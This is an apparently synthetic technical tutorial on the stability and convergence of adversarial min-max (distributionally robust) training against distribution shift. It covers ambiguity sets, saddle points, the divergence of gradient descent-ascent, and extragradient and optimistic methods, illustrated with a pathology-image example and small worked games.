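# Stability of Adversarial Min-Max Training for Robustness to Distribution Shift

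## The game between a learner and a source of shifted data

Adversarial min-max training prepares a machine-learning model for data that differ from its original training data. A second algorithm, the adversary, keeps supplying data on which the model does badly, and the model trains on them. The model is adjusted to lower its loss (a measure of its error) while the adversary chooses data that raise it, so the training is a game rather than an ordinary search for a minimum. Such a game can settle, cycle or stall, and the model may still be poor even if the game settles.

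A developer trains a network to detect tumour in microscope images of lymph node tissue, using slides from a few hospitals, and wants it to work in others. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with naturally occurring shifts, includes this test, using small patches of tissue from five hospitals. After ordinary training, the network correctly classified 93.2% of new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% of patches from a hospital not included in training. Accuracy varied considerably between runs (standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points), and because the two figures come from different patches, part of the gap may arise because the new hospital's slides are harder to classify. Earlier work on similar images attributes most of the variation between hospitals to differences in staining, the use of dyes to make tissue visible.

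Large pretrained models have not removed the problem. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their robustness varied widely. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises the results, reporting that for nine of the ten, the researchers could predict an image's medical centre with 93 to 99% accuracy, and that the models' mistakes tended to correlate with the centre rather than the biology. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that a later test, PathoROB, covered 20 models and 34 centres and again found persistent sensitivity to non-biological variation.

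If the tumour network is the learner, its adversary would produce patches that could plausibly come from hospitals outside the training set, with paler or darker stains or another scanner's colours, and would concentrate on those the network gets wrong.

### What can shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data, P, and that of the data met in use, Q. Both are distributions over pairs of an input x (a patch) and a label y (tumour or normal). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, sorts shifts by what changes and what stays fixed:

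- In covariate shift the inputs change and the relation of input to label holds. A new laboratory uses a stronger dye, but tumour tissue is still tumour tissue.
- In label shift the frequencies of the labels change while each class keeps its appearance, as when a cancer centre receives more malignant samples than a general hospital.
- In concept shift the relation of input to label changes, so that pathologists at the new hospital would give the same patch a different label.

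Koh and colleagues balanced tumour and normal patches in both the training and the test set, so label shift cannot explain their 23-point drop.

As Zhao warns, these names help only if the part that is supposed to stay fixed does. Some shifts are beyond any method. Suppose a certain kind of image never occurs in the training data and nothing constrains its label. Two possible worlds can then agree on every training example but require opposite answers on those images. A learner that sees only the training data gives the same answers in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one. Robustness to shift therefore rests on an assumption about which shifts can happen.

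Koh and colleagues also distinguish domain generalisation, where the test data come from domains absent from training, such as a new hospital, from subpopulation shift, where the domains are the same but their proportions change. This matters for the choice of adversary because one that can only reweight the training slides can simulate a change in proportions, but not a stain that none of those slides has.

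### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the learner parameters θ with the lowest expected loss under P. Robust training replaces P with the worst member of a set U of candidate distributions:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here ℓ is the loss on one example and E_Q is the average over data from Q. The ambiguity set U is the set of distributions from which the adversary may choose. Training on this objective is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). The inner maximisation is the adversary's search for the worst Q with θ fixed, and its maximum value is the worst-case loss Φ(θ). For the tumour network, Φ(θ) is the expected loss at the worst hospital that U allows.

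The usual ambiguity set is a ball containing all distributions within some distance ε of the training distribution P. Wen and Yang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling*, give three requirements for a good set. It should contain varied distributions, including ones with data that P never produces. These distributions should stay consistent with P, or the learner will give up average accuracy to guard against implausible data. The inner maximisation should also be feasible. These requirements conflict, and the choice of distance determines which one is compromised. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, a common choice, makes the problem easier but lets the adversary only reweight what P already contains. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must move between data points and how far, allows new images but makes the search much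 harder.

The size of the family of target distributions matters as much as its shape. Zhao points out that too large a family includes some distributions with arbitrary labels, which makes the goal impossible, while too narrow a family can miss the shift that occurs in deployment. The developer cannot calculate from the training slides alone how much the next hospital's data will differ from the other hospitals' data.

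*Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the adversary's gain instead of setting a hard limit on how far the adversary can move from P. The penalty is the squared Wasserstein distance from P divided by 2λ, so a larger λ reduces the penalty for a given distance and encourages the adversary to move further.

The adversary also needs parameters that an algorithm can adjust. Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig proposed representing the worst-case distribution by a generative model, a network that produces data, with its own parameters. *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) describes the result as a game between these parameters and the learner's. Let ψ be the adversary's parameters and L(θ, ψ) the expected loss on the data that ψ yields, less any penalty. The min-max problem is to find the θ that minimises the maximum of L(θ,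 ψ) over ψ.

### Saddle points and gradient descent-ascent

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never goes below the graph, as in a bowl, and concave if the line never goes above the graph, as in a dome. L is convex-concave if it is convex in θ for every fixed ψ and concave in ψ for every fixed θ.

A saddle point is a pair (θ*, ψ*) from which neither player gains by moving alone:

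L(θ*, ψ) ≤ L(θ*, ψ*) ≤ L(θ, ψ*) for all θ and ψ

Game theorists call the same thing a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game. The basic algorithm for finding one is gradient descent-ascent (GDA), in which the learner steps down the gradient of L and the adversary steps up it:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇θ L(θₖ, ψₖ)

ψₖ₊₁ = ψₖ + η ∇ψ L(θₖ, ψₖ)

Here k counts the steps and η is the step size, which may differ between the two players. If the adversary finished its inner maximisation before every learner step, the learner would be descending Φ. GDA reduces computation by having the adversary take only one step, so the learner updates against data that is not yet the worst case.

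A game in which each side chooses one number shows what can go wrong. Stains range from 0 (pale) to 1 (dark). The learner tunes itself to a stain θ, the adversary supplies a stain ψ, and the loss is (θ − ψ)². The best θ is 1/2, with a worst-case loss of 1/4, because any other θ is more than 1/2 from one end of the scale. The game has no saddle point because, for any ψ, the learner minimizes the loss by setting θ = ψ, and the adversary can then raise it by changing ψ. The loss is convex in θ, as the usual theorem guaranteeing a saddle point requires, but it is also convex in ψ, where the theorem requires concavity.

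When GDA starts from θ = 0.4 and ψ = 0.6 with a small step size, the adversary moves to 1, the end of the scale, and stays there. The learner follows, and the loss and both gradients shrink to zero. This looks like success on a training plot, even though the learner has tuned itself to the darkest stain and its loss on the palest is 1, four times the worst-case loss for a learner at the midpoint.

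The game has a saddle point again if we describe the same adversary as choosing a mixture, with a share q of dark slides and 1 − q of pale ones. The expected loss is then (1 − q)θ² + q(1 − θ)², which is linear in q and therefore concave, and the saddle point is at θ = q = 1/2. An expected loss is always linear in the distribution over which it is averaged, but it may not be concave in the parameters of a network that generates that distribution. Convexity in θ is a separate condition, which deep networks do not satisfy.

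### What "converges" and "stable" mean

Papers on min-max training claim convergence in at least three senses, and a proof of one need not deliver the others.

Last-iterate convergence means that the pair (θₖ, ψₖ) itself approaches a fixed pair. Practitioners mostly want this because they keep the network from the end of the run. The GDA run above converges in this sense, which shows that last-iterate convergence alone guarantees little.

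Average-iterate convergence means that the running mean of the parameters converges, even if the parameters themselves do not. If each player in the stain game in turn makes its best reply instead of taking a small step, the learner jumps between 0 and 1 forever, but the mean of its positions approaches 1/2, the right answer. Averaging matters because plain GDA can circle a saddle point without reaching it, even in some convex-concave games. When the loss is convex in θ, the loss at the averaged parameters is no higher than the average of the losses. Deep networks lack this guarantee because their loss is generally not convex in the weights.

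In the remaining sense, a theorem guarantees a θ at which the gradient of Φ is no larger than some small ε, so that small changes to the learner barely reduce the worst-case loss. (Where Φ has a corner, as it has at 1/2 in the stain game, theorists use the gradient of a smoothed version.) The bad GDA run fails this test because Φ includes the adversary's full reply and has a slope of 2 at θ = 1. The guarantee is still modest, because a point with zero gradient, called a stationary point, may be a saddle point of the game, a mediocre local minimum or a plateau. Convergence theorems for neural-network learners are often of this type, including the one that Cheng and colleagues give for an adversary that moves data points, which guarantees only a stationary point.

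"Stable" is ambiguous too. Dynamic stability means that the updates return to the solution after a small disturbance. The end point θ = ψ = 1 is not dynamically stable. If ψ moves to 0.99 while θ stays at 1, the adversary's gradient changes sign, and GDA then moves both parameters down to 0. Real training disturbs the parameters at every step because it estimates gradients from small random batches of data.

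A training procedure has algorithmic stability if replacing one training example, here one patch out of many thousands, changes the trained model's loss very little. Theorists use this property to bound generalisation error, the gap between the loss on the training data and the loss on fresh data from the same distribution. Neither kind of stability implies the other. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same network is perfectly stable in this sense but useless, while a run may return after every disturbance to a solution that has memorised individual slides. The bound also does not cover data from another hospital, which may follow a different distribution.

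### How the game differs from a GAN

Adversarial training is also used in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce synthetic images. A GAN also has two players, a generator that turns random noise into images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator is trained to make the discriminator classify its images as real, so ideally it ends up reproducing the data distribution. GANs and robust training use much the same alternating gradient steps, so GAN failures such as cycling, or collapse onto a few outputs, are relevant to robust training.

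In robust training, the generator's objective improves when the learner's loss rises. If the generator copied the training data, the learner would face only the ordinary training loss, which it can already reduce by ordinary means, so the generator does better by departing from the data. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat imitation and robust generation as separate tasks. They guarantee that the output approaches the data distribution in imitation, and that the min-max optimisation reaches a stationary point in robust generation. Reaching a stationary point does not by itself ensure that the images look like anything a hospital would produce.

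Only the ambiguity set, or the penalty that replaces it, keeps the adversary's output realistic. Cheng and colleagues give a small example where the data are points in a plane and the loss is a point's first coordinate. With their penalty, the adversary's best move is to shift every point by λ in that direction. Without the penalty there is no best move, because a longer shift always increases the loss. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) separates two constraints on a neural generator. The family of generators determines which kinds of change are possible, and a divergence limits how large those changes can be.

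For the tumour network, the constraint has to cover labels as well as images. Otherwise, the adversary's easiest way to raise the loss is to relabel a clear image of a tumour as normal. A limit on the distance between images would not prevent this, because the image has not changed. A developer can prevent it by letting the adversary alter the image but not the label. This assumes that the alteration does not remove the tumour.

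## What convexity guarantees, and how the update rule matters

In the stain game, the result depends on who moves first: with best play the loss is 1/4 if the learner commits first and zero if the adversary does. A player never does worse by moving second, because the second mover sees the first move before replying. For any loss and any two sets of choices, therefore,

max over ψ of min over θ of L(θ, ψ) ≤ min over θ of max over ψ of L(θ, ψ)

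Minimax theorems give conditions under which the two sides are equal, so that the order of play does not matter.

### The minimax theorems

John von Neumann proved the first of these theorems in 1928. It covers games in which each player has a finite list of options and chooses a probability for each. The expected loss is then bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's probabilities while the other player's stay fixed. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, extended the result to far more general sets and losses, under these conditions:

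- Both players choose from sets that are convex (containing the straight line between any two of their points) and compact (for a finite number of parameters, closed and bounded).
- For every fixed ψ the loss is quasi-convex in θ, so the choices of θ with a loss of at most c form a convex set, whatever the level c. For every fixed θ it is quasi-concave in ψ, which is the same requirement for a loss of at least c. Every convex-concave loss qualifies.
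- The loss is lower semicontinuous in θ and upper semicontinuous in ψ, which restricts the way it can jump. Every continuous loss qualifies.

Sion also showed that only one of the two sets needs to be compact. The condition on jumps is harder to relax. In his counterexample, the learner and the adversary each pick a number from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 if the learner picks 0 and the adversary's number is below 1/2, or if the learner picks 1 and the adversary's number is at least 1/2. Otherwise the loss is 1. This loss is quasi-convex and quasi-concave as required, yet the learner can always get a loss of 0 by moving second, while the adversary can force a loss of 1 if the learner moves first.

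When the loss is continuous and both sets are compact, equality also gives a saddle point. It consists of the θ* that minimises the worst-case loss Φ and the ψ* that maximises the lowest loss the learner can achieve. If V is the common value, the adversary cannot push the loss above V against θ*, and the learner cannot bring it below V against ψ*. The loss at (θ*, ψ*) is therefore exactly V, and neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

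In distributionally robust optimisation, the expected loss is linear in the distribution Q, so the theorem applies if the loss is convex in θ, the ambiguity set is convex, and the compactness and continuity conditions hold. There is then a distribution Q* in the set for which the robust learner also minimises the expected loss. In the stain game with mixtures, Q* is half pale slides and half dark ones, and ordinary training on that mixture gives the robust answer, θ = 1/2. The developer still has to solve the game to find Q*, and if several values of θ minimise the loss on Q*, ordinary training may return one that is not robust.

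A realistic game can meet these conditions. Suppose the developer freezes all but the last layer of the tumour network, limits the size of that layer's weights and trains it with the logistic loss, while the adversary chooses how much weight each training hospital gets. The loss is then convex in the last layer's weights and linear in the hospitals' weights. A saddle point exists, but the theorems do not give a way to compute it.

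### Low regret and the average of a run

One way of finding a saddle point uses the notion of regret. Suppose both players make N choices, θ₁ to θ_N and ψ₁ to ψ_N. The learner's regret R₁ is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single θ chosen in hindsight. The adversary's regret R₂ is the total loss that the best single ψ would have caused, minus the total that actually occurred:

R₁ = Σ L(θₖ, ψₖ) − min over θ of Σ L(θ, ψₖ)

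R₂ = max over ψ of Σ L(θₖ, ψ) − Σ L(θₖ, ψₖ)

The argument then takes three steps.

1. Add the two regrets. The losses that actually occurred cancel, which leaves the adversary's best total in hindsight minus the learner's best total in hindsight.
2. Divide by N and let θ̄ and ψ̄ be the averages of the players' choices. Because L is convex in θ, L(θ̄, ψ) is at most the average of the losses L(θₖ, ψ), for every ψ. Because L is concave in ψ, L(θ, ψ̄) is at least the average of the losses L(θ, ψₖ), for every θ.
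3. Put the two together:

max over ψ of L(θ̄, ψ) − min over θ of L(θ, ψ̄) ≤ (R₁ + R₂)/N

The left-hand side is the duality gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing its own choice while the other keeps its part of the average pair. It is zero only at a saddle point. Φ(θ̄) exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most this gap, so a small gap means that the averaged learner is nearly as robust as any learner can be against this adversary. If each player's regret grows more slowly than N, the gap shrinks to zero.

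GDA keeps regret low when the gradients and the sets of choices are bounded. Write gₖ for the learner's gradient at step k, and compare the learner with some fixed θ. The step changes the squared distance between them by −2η gₖ·(θₖ − θ) + η²‖gₖ‖². Convexity makes gₖ·(θₖ − θ) at least as large as L(θₖ, ψₖ) − L(θ, ψₖ). So whenever the learner is doing worse than θ, its step brings it closer to θ, apart from the small η² term, and this can only go on for so long. If the starting distance is at most D and no gradient is longer than G, summing over the run gives

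R₁ ≤ D²/(2η) + ηG²N/2

A step size proportional to 1/√N makes both terms grow as √N. The same bound holds for the adversary, so the gap of the average pair falls as 1/√N. *Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) quotes this standard result and adds that it guarantees nothing about the last pair, even in convex-concave games. With a fixed step size η, the error of the average stops falling at a level proportional to η, according to a bound in the lecture slides *Robustness in Machine Learning and Optimization* (Ozdaglar, 2020).

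Low regret doesn't guarantee anything about the players' final pair of choices, because regret is a sum over the whole run. Two players can circle a saddle point forever and still have low regret, since each does badly on one side of the circle and well on the other. Follow-the-regularised-leader is a large family of low-regret methods that includes gradient descent. Daskalakis, in *Improving GANs using Game Theory and Statistics*, cites a result by Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras that no method in this family has a general guarantee that the players' actual choices converge.

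The second step also requires convexity and concavity, whereas Sion's theorem requires only quasi-convexity and quasi-concavity. The step fails for two neural networks, so Daskalakis and colleagues rule out averaging the weights and look for methods whose last iterate converges.

### Plain GDA on f(x, y) = xy

The simplest game that separates the average from the last iterate has the loss f(x, y) = xy. The learner chooses x to lower it and the adversary chooses y to raise it. It is linear in each variable, so it is convex-concave, and its only saddle point is (0, 0). The gradients are y for the learner and x for the adversary, which gives the simultaneous GDA step

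x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = x² − 2ηxy + η²y² + y² + 2ηxy + η²x² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The cross terms cancel, and the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. With η = 0.1, the squared distance after 100 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70 times its starting value, so the distance is about 1.64 times as large. The distance grows because each step is perpendicular to the line joining the pair to the saddle point, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle always ends outside the circle. A smaller η slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

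The average of the pairs can approach (0, 0) even as the pairs themselves move away. Each step moves the pair by η times its current position, rotated by 90 degrees. Summing the steps shows that the average's distance from (0, 0) is the distance between the first and last pairs, divided by ηN. After the 100 steps above, the average lies at about 0.26 of the starting distance. If the developer plans a longer run and sets η = 1/√N, the last pair ends about 1.65 times as far out as it began, however large N is, while the average's distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the developer instead keeps η = 0.1 and continues the run, the average eventually moves away too. After 1,000 steps, the pair is about 145 times as far out as at the start, and the average is about 1.4 times as far. The regret theorem does not cover this run because the players are not confined to a bounded set.

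Daskalakis and colleagues proved that GDA diverges on this kind of game from any non-zero start. In a simulation, they had one player search for the point (3, 4) in a bilinear game and limited the size of the other player's parameters. GDA then cycled around the solution, and the average of its iterates was correct. Adding momentum, a gradient penalty or extra steps for the maximising player did not remove the cycle, though the extra steps narrowed it most. A similar rotation occurs in the Dirac-GAN, a GAN with one parameter per player.

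Alternating GDA changes one detail. The learner moves first, and the adversary computes its gradient at the learner's new position:

x′ = x − ηy

y′ = y + ηx′

Each step still takes one gradient per player, though the two gradients can no longer be computed in parallel. Substituting the first line into the second shows that x² + y² − ηxy keeps the same value after every step, so for η below 2 the pair stays on an ellipse around the solution. With η = 0.1, its distance from the solution never differs from the starting distance by more than about 5%. Since the pair stays bounded, its average approaches (0, 0) at the rate 1/N even with a fixed step size. Changing only the timing of the updates, with the same step size, therefore turns an outward spiral into a closed orbit. These results hold for this game and do not give a general rate for convex-concave losses.

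### Updates that look ahead

GDA responds to where the opponent stood before the step. The proximal point method uses the gradients at the pair where the step ends:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇θ L(θₖ₊₁, ψₖ₊₁)

ψₖ₊₁ = ψₖ + η ∇ψ L(θₖ₊₁, ψₖ₊₁)

The unknown pair appears on both sides, so the algorithm has to solve for it. This means finding the saddle point of the original loss plus ‖θ − θₖ‖²/(2η) minus ‖ψ − ψₖ‖²/(2η). The added terms penalise the players for moving far from θₖ and ψₖ.

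On xy the equations give x = x′ + ηy′ and y = y′ − ηx′, which is a GDA step run backwards. Each step therefore divides the squared distance to the solution by 1 + η², whereas a GDA step multiplies it by that factor. For general convex-concave losses, the error of the average falls as 1/N for any positive η. A larger step size improves the bound but makes each inner problem harder. Solving a small min-max problem at every step usually takes too much computation, so the method serves mainly as a standard that faster updates approximate.

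Galina Korpelevich's extragradient method, published in 1976, is one such approximation. It takes a trial GDA step, computes the gradients at the trial pair, then goes back and uses those gradients for the real step. On xy the trial pair is (x − ηy, y + ηx), so the real step is

x′ = x − η(y + ηx) = (1 − η²)x − ηy

y′ = y + η(x − ηy) = (1 − η²)y + ηx

The cross terms cancel again when squared and added, which leaves

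x′² + y′² = [(1 − η²)² + η²](x² + y²) = (1 − η² + η⁴)(x² + y²)

With η = 0.1, each step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 0.01 + 0.0001 = 0.9901, so after 100 steps the distance is 0.9901⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61 of its starting value. The exact proximal factor is 1/1.01 ≈ 0.990099, so the approximation is very close at this step size. On this game the method converges for any η below 1.

Extragradient needs two gradients per player per step, twice as many as GDA. With the same 100 gradients per player, it can take only 50 steps, which bring the distance to about 0.78.

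Optimistic GDA, which Popov introduced in 1980 and Daskalakis and colleagues proposed for training GANs, avoids the second gradient by making a forecast. It assumes that the gradient will change over the coming step as much as it changed over the last one, and so uses twice the current gradient minus the previous one:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − 2η ∇θ L(θₖ, ψₖ) + η ∇θ L(θₖ₋₁, ψₖ₋₁)

ψₖ₊₁ = ψₖ + 2η ∇ψ L(θₖ, ψₖ) − η ∇ψ L(θₖ₋₁, ψₖ₋₁)

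The forecast is accurate when the opponent changes slowly. The algorithm stores the previous gradient and computes only one new gradient per player at each step. On xy with η = 0.1 and a plain GDA first step, the distance to the equilibrium again falls to about 0.61 of its initial value after 100 steps.

*A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) showed that, for any smooth loss, one step of extra-gradient or optimistic gradient differs from the proximal step only by terms of smaller order than η², whereas a GDA step differs at order η². For the loss xy, the η² term determines whether the iterates move away from the origin, which is the saddle point, or toward it.

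| Method | Where it takes the gradients | Cost per step | Distance on xy after 100 steps, η = 0.1 (start = 1) | Rate for the average, convex-concave losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | Current pair | One gradient per player | 1.64 | 1/√N |
| Alternating GDA | Current pair, then after the learner's move | One gradient per player | Between 0.95 and 1.05 | 1/N on xy |
| Extragradient | Trial pair | Two gradients per player | 0.61 | 1/N |
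| Optimistic GDA | Forecast from the last two pairs | One gradient per player | 0.61 | 1/N |
| Proximal point | Pair reached by the step | A small min-max problem | 0.61 | 1/N |

### How fast the last pair converges

In 2004, Nemirovski proved that extragradient achieves the table's 1/N rate for averages on compact sets. *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods* (Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil, 2019) proved the same rate for both extragradient and optimistic gradient without assuming in advance that the sets are bounded. It first showed that the iterates of both methods stay within a bounded region around a saddle point, which the iterates of GDA on xy do not. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) notes that this rate matches the known lower bound, so it is the best possible for methods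 of this kind.

The guarantees are weaker for the last pair. Ozdaglar reports joint work with Golowich, Pattathil and Daskalakis showing that the duality gap at extragradient's last pair falls as 1/√N, given a further smoothness condition. They also found bilinear games on which it falls no faster. Cutting the gap to a tenth therefore takes about ten times as many steps for the average and, in the worst case, about a hundred times as many for the last pair.

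The proof is easiest to follow for the proximal point method. Each step reduces the squared distance to a saddle point by at least the squared length of the step. These reductions cannot total more than the squared starting distance, so at least one of N steps has a squared length of at most 1/N of that amount. The length of a step is η times the length of the gradient, and the gradient never grows from one step to the next, so the length of the last gradient is of order 1/√N. A short gradient implies a small duality gap. With extragradient, the gradient can grow, but only slightly.

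This slow worst case is consistent with the steady shrinking on xy because the rate depends on the game. For a bilinear loss xᵀBy with a square, full-rank matrix B, Mokhtari and colleagues' unified analysis shows that extragradient and optimistic GDA reduce the distance to the solution by a constant factor over time. The factor is 1 − c/κ, where c is a constant and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of BᵀB. For xy, κ is 1. If the players barely affect each other in some direction, κ is huge and the factor is close to 1. The slow examples are games of this kind, and because of them no single constant factor holds for all bilinear games. *Interaction Matters* (2018) had already proved the constant-factor result for optimistic GDA, where Daskalakis and colleagues had shown only that the last pair gets within a distance proportional to √η of the solution.

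Adversaries that choose probabilities, such as weights over hospitals, often use mirror descent, a form of gradient descent with a measure of distance suited to the set of choices. It has the same weakness. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) shows that the plain version can fail on a bilinear game with a unique solution and that adding an extragradient step fixes the problem.

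### Why curvature makes plain GDA converge

Plain GDA converges when the loss curves enough in both players' parameters. A loss is μ-strongly convex in θ if it remains convex after subtracting (μ/2)‖θ‖², which means it curves upward at least as much as that parabola. It is μ-strongly concave in ψ if it curves downward at least as much.

Let z stand for the pair (θ, ψ) and F(z) for the learner's gradient followed by minus the adversary's gradient. A GDA step is then z′ = z − ηF(z), and its squared distance from the saddle point z* is

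‖z′ − z*‖² = ‖z − z*‖² − 2η F(z)·(z − z*) + η²‖F(z)‖²

Convexity and concavity guarantee only that F(z)·(z − z*) is not negative. On xy it is exactly zero, and nothing offsets the last term. Strong convexity and strong concavity make it at least μ‖z − z*‖². If the gradients are also smooth enough that ‖F(z)‖ is at most ℓ‖z − z*‖, then

‖z′ − z*‖² ≤ (1 − 2ημ + η²ℓ²)‖z − z*‖²

The helpful term is proportional to η and the harmful one to η², so the helpful term is larger when η is below 2μ/ℓ².

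Adding 0.05x² − 0.05y² to xy gives μ = 0.1. With η = 0.1, the GDA step becomes x′ = 0.99x − 0.1y and y′ = 0.99y + 0.1x, and the squared distance is multiplied by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901 at each step. Extragradient has the same factor on the original game because its step on xy is exactly a GDA step on xy + (η/2)x² − (η/2)y², so looking ahead works like added curvature. With real curvature of 0.1, however, GDA converges only for step sizes below about 0.198. At η = 0.3, the factor is 1.03 and the pair spirals outward.

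This sensitivity makes GDA slow when μ is small compared with ℓ. The best step size in the bound is μ/ℓ², which gives a factor of 1 − (μ/ℓ)² per step. For extragradient and optimistic GDA, Mokhtari and colleagues prove a factor of 1 − cμ/ℓ for a constant c. If ℓ is 100 times μ, GDA's bound requires on the order of 10,000 steps for a given proportional reduction, while the bounds for the other two methods require on the order of 100.

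A developer can add the missing curvature by penalising large weights and large departures from the training data, but the second penalty reduces robustness. For the penalty from the previous section, the squared Wasserstein distance divided by 2λ, Cheng, Xie and colleagues point out that a small enough λ makes the adversary's search for each shifted data point strongly concave but also confines the adversary to small shifts.

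The stain game shows an extreme case. Suppose all training slides have stain 0.3 and the adversary's penalty is 2(ψ − 0.3)². The penalised loss, (θ − ψ)² − 2(ψ − 0.3)², is strongly convex in θ and strongly concave in ψ, and GDA with small steps converges to θ = ψ = 0.3. The adversary's stain still matches the training data, so the learner is the same one that ordinary training would have produced. Its loss on the darkest stain is 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 of a learner at the midpoint. If the developer lowers the penalty's coefficient below 1, the loss is convex in ψ again and the saddle point disappears.

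GDA can converge without the penalty when the adversary mixes pale and dark slides. The expected loss is then strongly convex in θ but only linear in q, the share of dark slides, so the bound above does not apply. GDA still converges to the saddle point at θ = q = 1/2 if it starts nearby and uses any step size below 1/2. This happens because a change in q shifts the learner's best θ, and the loss's curvature in θ then damps the motion of both players.

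## Why the guarantees do not carry over to deep networks

The convergence results for GDA and its faster variants assume a convex-concave loss, but the loss in a game between deep networks is not convex-concave. Two small examples first show what goes wrong.

### Averages and the order of play

The smallest network with more than one layer multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and then w₂. If the input and the target are both 1, its squared error is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a loss of 0, but their average, (0, 0), gives a loss of 1. The gradient is also zero there, so continuing to train from the average would make no progress. Larger networks have many such equivalent solutions, because swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the output.

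The regret argument needs convexity in both the averaging step and the proof that GDA has low regret. A developer could avoid needing it for averaging by saving the networks from a whole run and picking one at random for each prediction, since the expected loss is then the average of their losses. The low-regret proof relies on each gradient step bringing the learner closer to any fixed θ that does better. This fails at (0, 0), where the loss is 1 higher than at (1, 1) but the gradient is zero. A learner that starts there never moves, so its regret grows by 1 at every step.

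The order of play can matter. Suppose the learner chooses x to minimize the loss sin(x + y), and the adversary chooses y to maximize it. If the learner moves first, the adversary can answer any x with y = π/2 − x, which raises the loss to 1. If the adversary moves first, the learner can always bring the loss down to −1. The min-max value is therefore 1 and the max-min value is −1. The two would be equal if the game had a saddle point, so it has none. Restricting x and y to the range from 0 to 2π changes neither value. The sets are then convex and compact and the loss is continuous, so the saddle point is missing only because of the shape of the loss.

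Both gradients of this loss equal cos(x + y), so at each GDA step the learner subtracts from x exactly what the adversary adds to y, and x + y never changes. From (0, 0), x falls by η and y rises by η at every step, so neither player converges even though the loss stays at 0.

### Local minimax points

In robust training the learner commits first, so the natural target without a saddle point is a minimiser of the worst-case loss Φ. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, define a minimax point as a pair (θ*, ψ*) with

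L(θ*, ψ) ≤ L(θ*, ψ*) ≤ max over ψ′ of L(θ, ψ′) for all θ and ψ

The left-hand inequality is the same as for a saddle point, but the right-hand one lets the adversary respond to the learner's change. In the sine game, Φ is 1 everywhere, so no x is more robust than another, and every pair with x + y = π/2 satisfies both inequalities.

Checking this definition requires a search over everything the adversary could do. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan proposed a local version in 2020. A pair is a local minimax point if, for every small enough distance δ,

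L(θ*, ψ) ≤ L(θ*, ψ*) ≤ max over ψ′ within h(δ) of ψ* of L(θ, ψ′)

for all θ within δ of θ* and all ψ within δ of ψ*. The radius h(δ) must shrink to zero along with δ, but it may be larger than δ, because the adversary's best reply can move further than the learner did.

The loss −3x² + 4xy − y² has such a point at (0, 0). For a fixed x, the adversary's best reply is y = 2x, which gives Φ(x) = x², so x = 0 is the robust choice. But (0, 0) is not a saddle point, because with y held at 0 the learner could lower the loss by moving x in either direction. When both players use a step size of η = 0.1, GDA eventually moves away from (0, 0), with the distance growing by about 20% a step. If the developer cuts the learner's step size to 0.01 and leaves the adversary's at 0.1, y stays close enough to 2x that the learner's updates move x toward 0, and the distance eventually shrinks by about 4% a step.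 With small steps, GDA converges here only if the adversary's step size is more than three times the learner's.

Two-time-scale GDA uses a different step size for each player. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, cites a proof by Fiez and Ratliff that, with a large enough ratio between the step sizes, it converges from nearby starting points to differential Stackelberg equilibria, which are local minimax points with strict curvature. How large the ratio must be, and whether GDA also converges from distant starting points, depends on how the loss varies with the adversary's variables.

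### A nonconvex learner against a well-behaved adversary

The best-understood case is a loss that is μ-strongly concave in ψ and whose gradients change at most ℓ times as fast as the parameters. Let κ now be ℓ/μ, ρ the ratio of the adversary's step size to the learner's, and Δ the initial value of Φ minus its lowest value. A rough calculation gives ρ and the number of steps.

1. When the learner moves a distance d, the adversary's best reply moves by at most κd. Gao and Liu (2026), in *An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization*, prove a version of this for small moves under a weaker smoothness condition.
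2. An ascent step of size 1/ℓ removes at least a share 1/κ of the adversary's distance from its best reply. The lag therefore levels off at no more than about κ²d, where each step removes as much as the learner's next move adds.
3. This lag distorts the learner's gradient by up to ℓκ²d. With a step size of 1/(ρℓ), the learner moves about ‖∇Φ‖/(ρℓ) per step, so the distortion is up to κ²/ρ times the gradient itself. To keep it small, ρ has to be some multiple of κ².
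4. Until the gradient of Φ is shorter than ε, each step lowers Φ by an amount of order ε²/(κ²ℓ). The total cannot exceed Δ, so the run needs at most on the order of κ²ℓΔ/ε² steps.

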